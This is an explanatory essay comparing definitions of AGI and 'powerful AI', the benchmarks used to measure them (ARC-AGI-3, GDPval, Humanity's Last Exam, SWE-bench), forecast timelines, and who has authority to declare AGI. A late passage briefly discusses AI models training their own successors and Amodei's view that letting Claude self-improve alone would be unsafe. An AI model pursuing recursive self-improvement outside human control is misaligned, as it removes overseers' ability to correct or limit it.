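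The agents handled every stage after the question was set only in the shadow evaluations, and those are the cases that ended in rejection. In the other cases, people and the AI divided the stages in a way that suited the AI. This is a sensible way to do research, and it may produce important discoveries long before any system meets Amodei's definition. But it makes the successes poor evidence of what the same models would achieve without people to choose the problem and recognise a bad answer.

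People also did all of the experiments in Anthropic's biology laboratory. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment, with suitable safeguards. That would shorten the wait between a hypothesis and its test. But the cells would grow no faster, and someone would still have to decide which of the 19 reports were worth testing.

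## How benchmark-based definitions of AGI compare

Mathematicians, biologists and conference referees each judged the cases above by their own standards, so their verdicts are hard to combine. Several groups have tried to avoid this problem by defining AGI with fixed tasks, a comparison to humans and a score.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that three of the best-known definitions of AGI measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. As a test, Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological tests and learning did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence about jobs.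 Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so another judge might score them differently.

### Google DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) models its scale on the levels of driving automation. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

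| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional, originally "Virtuoso" | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

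The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so the comparison for English writing includes only people who are fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it does not need a body.

A typical Nobel laureate falls between the thresholds for the top two levels, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The old Virtuoso level begins at the 99th percentile, so if the world has 10 million working researchers, 100,000 of them reach it. The 235 or so living laureates in science, medicine and economics, even with a hundred equally able researchers for each, would number fewer than 24,000, or the top 0.24 percent. A system could therefore reach the Virtuoso level and still be well below a laureate. To be Superhuman, it would have to beat the best person alive, not just a typical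 laureate.

This assumes the home-field reading, which compares the system with laureates in their own subjects. On the visitor reading, the threshold could be as low as Competent, since a physics laureate may write fiction no better than an average novelist. On the world-best reading, the threshold is Superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the top of the scale higher still, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. A million cooperating copies of powerful AI might meet that standard even if a single copy could not.

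Morris and colleagues did not supply a test for their levels. They think a system should have to pass a very high percentage of a varied and regularly updated set of tasks, but probably not all, and they do not set the exact share. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because a critic only needs to find ordinary tasks it cannot do. In September 2023, they rated the leading language models as Emerging. The models were already Competent at short essays and simple programs, but not at most other tasks. There seems to be no later official rating, and one from 2023 is little help in judging GPT-6 Astra.

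The scale for breadth is also coarse, with only two levels, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes graded levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to work successfully in most human cognitive domains.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which proposes a method for measuring how close a system is to human ability. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests with the same tools. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed.

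This comparison group is weaker than the skilled adults in the 2023 paper, and even its 99th percentile is far below a laureate's level. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

However, few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 11 would. A system that did so would be more consistent across the faculties than most people, probably including many laureates.

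Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including learning, attention and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

Levels describe uneven abilities better than a single threshold does, because separate ratings would distinguish a system that is superhuman at proofs from one that is fairly good at everything. Levels also let governments prepare for risks that may appear before AGI does. But until people agree on the tests, they can rate a new system more or less as they like.

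### A well-educated adult in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A system qualifies by scoring 100 points across ten domains, which come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that many modern IQ tests follow. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

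| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the points GPT-5 misses are for things people find easy, such as recalling the previous day's conversation or repeating a rhythm. Full marks also require only modest ability. The mathematics domain, for example, stops at calculus, so GPT-5 gets the same 10 points that a Fields medallist would.

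Hendrycks and colleagues made the battery a list of tasks to grade by hand rather than a fixed set of questions, because developers can train a model on a fixed set, and a model can answer the questions without having the ability they are meant to test. The drawback is that two graders may give different scores.

The most common criticism is that the total score hides weaknesses, just as averaging laureate scores across fields does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent despite a kind of amnesia, with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

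Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to correct the total with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest domains count for more, and as p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric average. Fourati then averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's from 58 percent (one point above the original figure) to 24 percent.

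Penalising imbalance is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is partly arbitrary. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric average zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16 percent. Replacing them with 1 percent would give about 39 percent, and no memory test is precise enough to show which replacement is right. The measure is also very sensitive to improvement in the weakest domain. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric average would rise from 16 to about 55 percent.

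Fourati argues that 24 percent is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for 2026 models. GPT-6 Astra would probably beat GPT-5's 57 percent, but the margin depends partly on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long working memories and search tools as workarounds that hide a missing ability, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. An agent that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day could earn most of the memory points under Burnell and colleagues' approach but none under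 Hendrycks and colleagues' approach.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expected models' long working memories to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. METR's later results on week-long tasks suggest that such workarounds work on longer tasks than they expected, at least when the tasks are well defined.

A more basic worry is that tests made for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. People with large vocabularies usually reason well, so psychologists can learn something about reasoning from a vocabulary test. A language model has seen nearly every word in print, so we can learn much less about its reasoning this way. The battery can also mislead about people. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a laureate aged 100 would lose some for speed, but neither loss would be a good reason to doubt their general intelligence.

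Even so, a definition with a published breakdown forces people to be specific. Anyone who thinks GPT-5 was AGI has to explain why lasting memory does not matter, and people who see little progress in AI have to account for the rise in scores from 27 to 57 percent in about two and a half years. Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year.

### Learning something new

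François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, thinks that scores for existing skills measure the wrong thing. In 2019, he argued that a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly:

intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

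Suppose a program and a person play chess equally well, but the program needed 10 million games to learn and the person needed 5,000. By Chollet's measure, the person is far more intelligent if the person did not start with much more relevant knowledge.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". The third version is interactive. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) explains that an agent has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, infer their rules and goals, and plan its actions. The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, because a system that tries everything has not learned efficiently.

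ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software around the model during a test, and in particular from what it preserves between requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

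Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 percent also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, probably because Astra spent less effort working out the same things again.

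OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

The Standard score is better for comparing developers because every model gets the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with it, so the rise to 62.7 percent is real progress. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which mixes two harnesses. But the 99.9 percent score is a better guide to what people can do with Astra, because people who use it for long projects will normally let it keep its reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the adapter another workaround, but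 Chollet's measure is about learning, so it is strange to test a model by making it forget what it has just learned.

No score on ARC-AGI-3 automatically counts as AGI. Chollet has suggested that AGI will arrive when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, people should respond to a score of 99.9 percent by trying to write a harder test, and only repeated failure to find one would be strong evidence of AGI. The result is still impressive. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, calls it "the best model we've ever tested".

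ARC's strength is that developers cannot fully prepare a model for a game it has never seen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation" as what the games share with real work. These matter in research too, which makes ARC more relevant than an exam to Wolf's objection about yes-men. But every game has a goal and rules that its designer chose and that ordinary people can find quickly, whereas a biologist with an unexplained result does not know whether there is anything to find.

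### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of its focus on results and think economic value could serve as a yardstick. They object that some abilities have no clear price, and that legal or social obstacles can stop a capable system from being useful. They also place the charter's threshold at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, although "outperform humans" could mean a much lower threshold.

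The word "most" is ambiguous here, as it is in Amodei's definition, because it could refer to wages, hours or the number of different tasks. It also matters whether physical work counts, since nursing, building and cooking make up a large part of the economy. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

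Profit would be easier to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also create billions in economic value. Meeting a profit target would therefore show that a product was successful, but not that it was intelligent.

OpenAI introduced a more direct test, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied slightly less than half of the comparisons.

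A high GDPval score would still not show that a system meets the charter's definition. A system that wins 60 percent of all comparisons might win 60 percent in every occupation, or win every comparison in 60 percent of occupations and lose every one in the rest. These two cases would affect employers very differently. The tasks are also self-contained assignments, while a real job includes finding out what a client wants and dealing with the consequences of a mistake.

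EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, its flagship model. It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which another AI model judges the work. It reports Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A model rated d points above another has an expected win share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the top rating, 1785. GPT-5.2 had led an earlier list with 1428. If the scale stayed the same, GPT-5.5 should win about 89 percent of comparisons between the two. This is a large improvement, but the ratings only compare models with each other, so they do not show whether either model is better than a professional.

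One advantage of economic definitions is that employers can eventually test them with their own money. If companies in many industries gave most of their work to AI and kept doing so after the novelty wore off, that would be better evidence of useful ability than any exam score. But the evidence would come late, because companies adopt technology slowly even when it works. It would also be weak evidence that AI was smarter than a Nobel laureate, since a system could take over bookkeeping, customer service and most other office work without making a scientific discovery.

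### What a high score leaves open

None of these tests includes a measured score for Nobel laureates, so they have the same ceiling problem as intelligence tests. The usual response is to write harder questions, but this brings other problems.

Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best-known attempt. It has 2,500 questions by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and the first models tested got fewer than 10 percent right. A near-perfect score would show wider expert knowledge than any laureate has. However, each question has a short answer that its writer already knew. As with FrontierMath's solved problems, success is therefore weak evidence that a model can discover something new.

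Some of the answers also seem to be wrong, so a laureate could lose marks for answering correctly. FutureHouse, the laboratory behind Robin, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

Faulty questions matter most once a test is nearly saturated. A few mistakes in the answer key will not change the order of two models that score 40 and 60 percent. But if they score 94 and 96 percent on a test where 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, the higher-scoring model may be the one that reproduces more of the mistakes.

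OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, graded by automatic tests. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct code. A system that always wrote correct code in its own way might therefore fail these problems, 16 percent of the benchmark, and score only about 84 percent, while one that had memorized the accepted solutions could score higher. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

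Finally, a developer can change a score by changing the harness, as the two ARC results show. A harness can make a system more capable in practice, so this is not just a flaw in the tests. But a headline that gives one number for a model leaves out the harness, which may matter more than the choice of model.

### What benchmarks do better than the Nobel definition

The SWE-bench audit also shows an advantage of benchmarks, because OpenAI's staff could open each problem, identify the test that rejected good code and explain the test's flaw. Amodei's definition has no comparable list of items to inspect. If two people disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is smarter than a Nobel laureate in biology, they can't trace their disagreement to particular items.

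ARC Prize records each run together with the model's reasoning, which makes the runs easier to inspect. Its staff wrote out a winning strategy for every public game and used AI to compare it with what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did. They could then see where each model went wrong, which is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the model falls short of genius.

A benchmark is also repeatable. A second laboratory can run the same model with the same harness and should get a similar result, apart from random variation. It can also run later models on the same tasks, which is how we know Astra's 62.7 percent was a large improvement on Sol's 7.8. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is less repeatable because people grade it by hand, but they can still compare its ten separate scores.

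Comparison over time breaks down when a benchmark becomes saturated. Composite indices get around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch's Capabilities Index estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using a curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch fits all the curves together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test by using other models that have taken both models' tests. New, harder benchmarks can then extend the scale upwards.

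Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 144.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 146.9 and GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2. The ranges for Opus (141.7 to 150.5) and Sonnet (144.2 to 152.6) overlap, so it is not clear which is better. GPT-5.4 is more clearly ahead. Other indices use different tests and scales. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

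These numbers are useful for following a trend, but they hide jagged profiles, and no score on either index corresponds to a laureate.

### Passing one definition and failing another

A system could be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and still fail a battery of tests for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, for example, requires a score of 100 percent. A system might make important discoveries in biology, mathematics and programming year after year, but keep its records in files because it cannot permanently learn anything. If the graders do not count the files as memory, the system gets no points for long-term storage and cannot score above 90 percent. A system whose only weakness was repeating a rhythm would also fail, with a score of 99 percent.

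GPT-5.6 Sol is already a mild example of this mismatch. OpenAI says the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but its score on ARC-AGI-3 was still very low. OpenAI attributes the low score to the harness. Whatever the cause, anyone who judged Sol only by the ARC leaderboard would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

Amodei's full definition would rule out some of these cases. It requires a system to be more skilled than the most capable people at anything a person can do through a computer, including repeating a rhythm into a microphone. But it does not require a particular kind of memory, so a system that relied on files to remember things could qualify.

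It is easier to imagine a system that passes the battery but fails the Nobel definition. A score of 100 percent on the battery means matching one very proficient, well-educated adult, and almost no such adults could win a Nobel Prize. A system at that level could follow a film, remember last week's conversation and do calculus without ever having an idea worth a prize. Similarly, the people who set the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 did not have to be scientists. A system that fails the Nobel definition could still be important, because millions of fast copies of an ordinary educated adult might transform the economy.

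The table applies each definition to the systems available in late 2026.

| Definition | Comparator | Breadth | Test | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | Percentiles of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | No agreed test | No current official rating, "Emerging" in 2023 |
| Ten-domain battery | A well-educated adult | Full marks in all ten domains | Tasks that people grade by hand | No published score, GPT-5 had 57 percent in 2025 |
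| Chollet's skill acquisition | Ordinary people learning the same tasks | Any unfamiliar task | ARC-AGI-3, for games | Astra beats the typical person with one harness, but no score counts as AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans at work | Most economically valuable work | GDPval, for some office and professional tasks | Undecided, with no GDPval result for Astra |
| Powerful AI | A Nobel laureate, and the most capable people for computer work | Most relevant fields, plus the other properties | None | Not shown, since people still choose the broad questions and agents fail at much open-ended research |

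## How the wording changes forecasts, and who says the threshold is reached

A prediction of AGI by 2030 may be bold or timid, depending on which of these definitions the forecaster means. The same is true of powerful AI, since a system that only has to beat a laureate outside the laureate's own subject could arrive years before one that has to beat everyone alive. Amodei and Anthropic have predicted dates for powerful AI several times since 2024, and the earliest are now close enough to check.

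### The dates so far

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, in a web post about its White House submission, Anthropic cited the essay as expecting powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This was a stronger claim, since Amodei had given the earliest date he thought plausible, not the date he expected. The submission itself uses "could", but in it Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by 20 January 2029.

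In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, he said it would likely result if the scaling laws held for another year or two.

| Made in | Prediction | Period it points to | Can anyone judge it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026 | 2026 or any later year | Hardly, because "could" allows for a long delay |
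| March 2025, web post | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Until about March 2027 | Only if a system already qualifies |
| March 2025, submission | Will exist during this administration | Until January 2029 | Only if a system already qualifies |
| January 2026 | Could be one to two years away | 2027, or any later year | No |
| June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws hold for a year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | No |

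The forecast date for powerful AI seems to be receding. Measured to the middle of each range, it was about 22 months away in March 2025, 18 months away in January 2026 and still 18 months away in June, so the wait shrank by only four months in fifteen. This is only weak evidence that Amodei has become less optimistic, because one of the statements from him and Anthropic was an expectation, another a lower limit and the third a conditional forecast. "A year or two" is also too rough an estimate to change much in five months.

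In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a prediction that will be easier to score. Axios reported that he saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a model would not necessarily be powerful AI, since it could be very good at building language models and poor at biology. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives only "20XX?" as the date for "closing the loop", the stage in its timeline at which agents build and train new models themselves.

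In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic says it believes abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", as quoted by Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026), the company also claims there that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter, thezvi, concludes that closing this loop is the core of the business plan.

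None of these passages gives a year for powerful AI. Caution would be understandable, because the American law that protects listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

On 25 November, a week after the shares began trading, Amodei conceded that it might be necessary to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and that it would not be safe to let Claude do this alone. As Tahiti Infos points out, he did not say where the limit should be.

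### Which predictions can already be judged

Almost no outcome would count strongly against the 2024 prediction. Suppose Amodei meant that there was a 10 percent chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026, while a sceptic put the chance at 1 percent. If it does not arrive by then, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, because the sceptic gave that outcome 99 percent and Amodei gave it 90 percent. Non-arrival would count more against a stated expectation. If Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 60 percent chance by March 2027 and the sceptic gave 5 percent, non-arrival would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.40).

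Whether powerful AI has already arrived depends on how one reads the definition. Anthropic's March 2025 prediction used its own shorter definition, which is easier to meet. On the visitor reading, which compares models with a laureate in every field, including those unfamiliar to the laureate, the best models of late 2026 may well meet the intellectual part. They are surely better at programming than a typical chemistry laureate and better at mathematics than a typical laureate in medicine. They can also finish week-long software tasks about half the time, which is arguably enough for the autonomy Anthropic described. Someone could therefore make a respectable case that the prediction was correct.

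That case fails on the home-field reading, which requires a system to be as good at biology as laureates in biology. The best evidence so far is an enzyme system whose function nobody knows and whose discovery another group disputes. On the world-best reading, the two rejected machine-learning papers also count heavily against the claim.

Another problem with the June prediction is that Amodei can influence whether it comes true. In September, he said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If developers follow his advice and powerful AI arrives in 2031, he could fairly say that progress had not continued as his prediction assumed. Any forecast about a technology has this problem when the forecaster is helping to build it.

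### Forecasts of other targets

Other forecasters give dates from 2028 to the next century, but few of them are forecasting the same thing.

| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff | About 2028 or 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
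| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, survey of 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, survey of 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |

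The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes detailed scenarios, has the narrowest target, an "automated coder" that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts for this milestone earlier, to about 2028 for Kokotajlo and about 2030 for Lifland. An automated coder could be much less capable than a Nobel laureate. The group separately forecasts other milestones, including AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, which is much closer to what Amodei describes.

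Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has the most exact targets, because its users need to know in advance what will settle each question. For weakly general AI, a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90 percent on a test of common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to
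- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

These conditions are all much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet the forecasters don't expect a system to meet them until 2028. Some of the delay probably has little to do with ability. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so someone would have to organise a similar contest. It would also be hard to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, because developers train their models on much of the internet. That condition was a sensible guard against contamination when the question was written, but it now rules out systems because of how developers train them.

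The Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine, do well on question sets in 57 subjects and on programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Amodei's definition requires control of existing robots but sets no standard for their dexterity. A system that made a prize-level discovery every month could therefore be powerful AI but fail the Metaculus criteria because its robot couldn't assemble the car.

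*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they think there is an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. A forecaster with exactly these views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and would reach 50 percent some years later. News reports that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI make them seem to expect it sooner than they do.

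The institute has compared these experts' earlier forecasts with recent benchmark results and warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. However, AI has improved most on benchmarks, so an expert could be wrong about them and still be right that AI will not outperform a good professional in every occupation for decades.

### How much of the disagreement is about words?

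A survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, comes close to an experiment on how wording changes forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called full automation of labour.

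The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Because the researchers were assigned at random, the two groups should have had roughly the same opinions about AI progress, so the 69-year gap must come mainly from the questions. The dates are also in the wrong order. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

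The gap is better explained by the order of the questions than by a difference between capability and deployment. People asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and it is harder to picture a machine replacing a surgeon than to agree that machines will one day do "every task". Sarma and colleagues, in a review of AGI forecasting published by the RAND Corporation, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

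Between the same survey's 2022 and 2023 editions, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 while the question stayed the same, which gives a rough measure of how far opinions about progress had moved. Thirteen years is a large change for a single year, but it is less than a fifth of the difference between the two questions. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition does not change. For example, asking for the probability by a given year tends to produce later dates than asking for the year by which there is a given probability.

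Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially when the definition is fixed, even if they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, share a definition and a mathematical model, but their forecasts differ by about two years.

Amodei also disagrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts under either wording, at least if he means the world-best reading. Any system that outperforms the most capable people at everything done on a computer also outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at it, so powerful AI in this sense could hardly arrive before the institute's AGI. If Amodei is right about 2027 or 2028, the experts' median is more than 20 years too late. The time the panel would take to agree that AGI existed may explain part of the difference, but not 20 years of it.

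On the visitor reading, both forecasts could be right. AI might beat a typical laureate outside the laureate's own subject by 2027 and still be worse than a good tax lawyer until 2050. The home-field reading falls somewhere in between, because its standard is higher than the institute's but applies only to most fields, while the institute's applies to every occupation. Amodei told Big Technology, in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), that he was "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI would improve. It would help a great deal if he said which reading he meant.

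### Who could declare it

Several people have announced that AGI has arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted in December 2026 that many chief executives had suggested we already have it. These statements had no formal effect because no law or contract gave the speakers authority to decide.

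OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave OpenAI's board the power to decide when the company had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to declare it early and Microsoft had an equally strong incentive to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

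The panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but the announcement did not name its members or explain how they would test a system. They would have faced all the difficulties described in the previous sections, with billions of dollars depending on the result. The companies seem to have reconsidered. Under a revision in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. It is unclear whether the panel still formally exists, but its most important decision is no longer needed.

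Aguilera Briones proposes asking these questions about every definition. The framework, DAF-AGI, has five criteria for judging whether a definition is fit to settle disputes. It also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. The table applies three of these questions to the thresholds discussed here.

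| Threshold | Who wrote it | Who decides whether a system has reached it | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Amodei | Nobody | Amodei, and Anthropic in practice |
| AGI in the October 2025 contract | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Both companies together |
| General AI on Metaculus | Users and staff of the website | Metaculus staff | Metaculus staff |
| AGI in the expert survey | Forecasting Research Institute | A majority of its panel | The institute |
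| Anthropic's safety thresholds | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's safety thresholds | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

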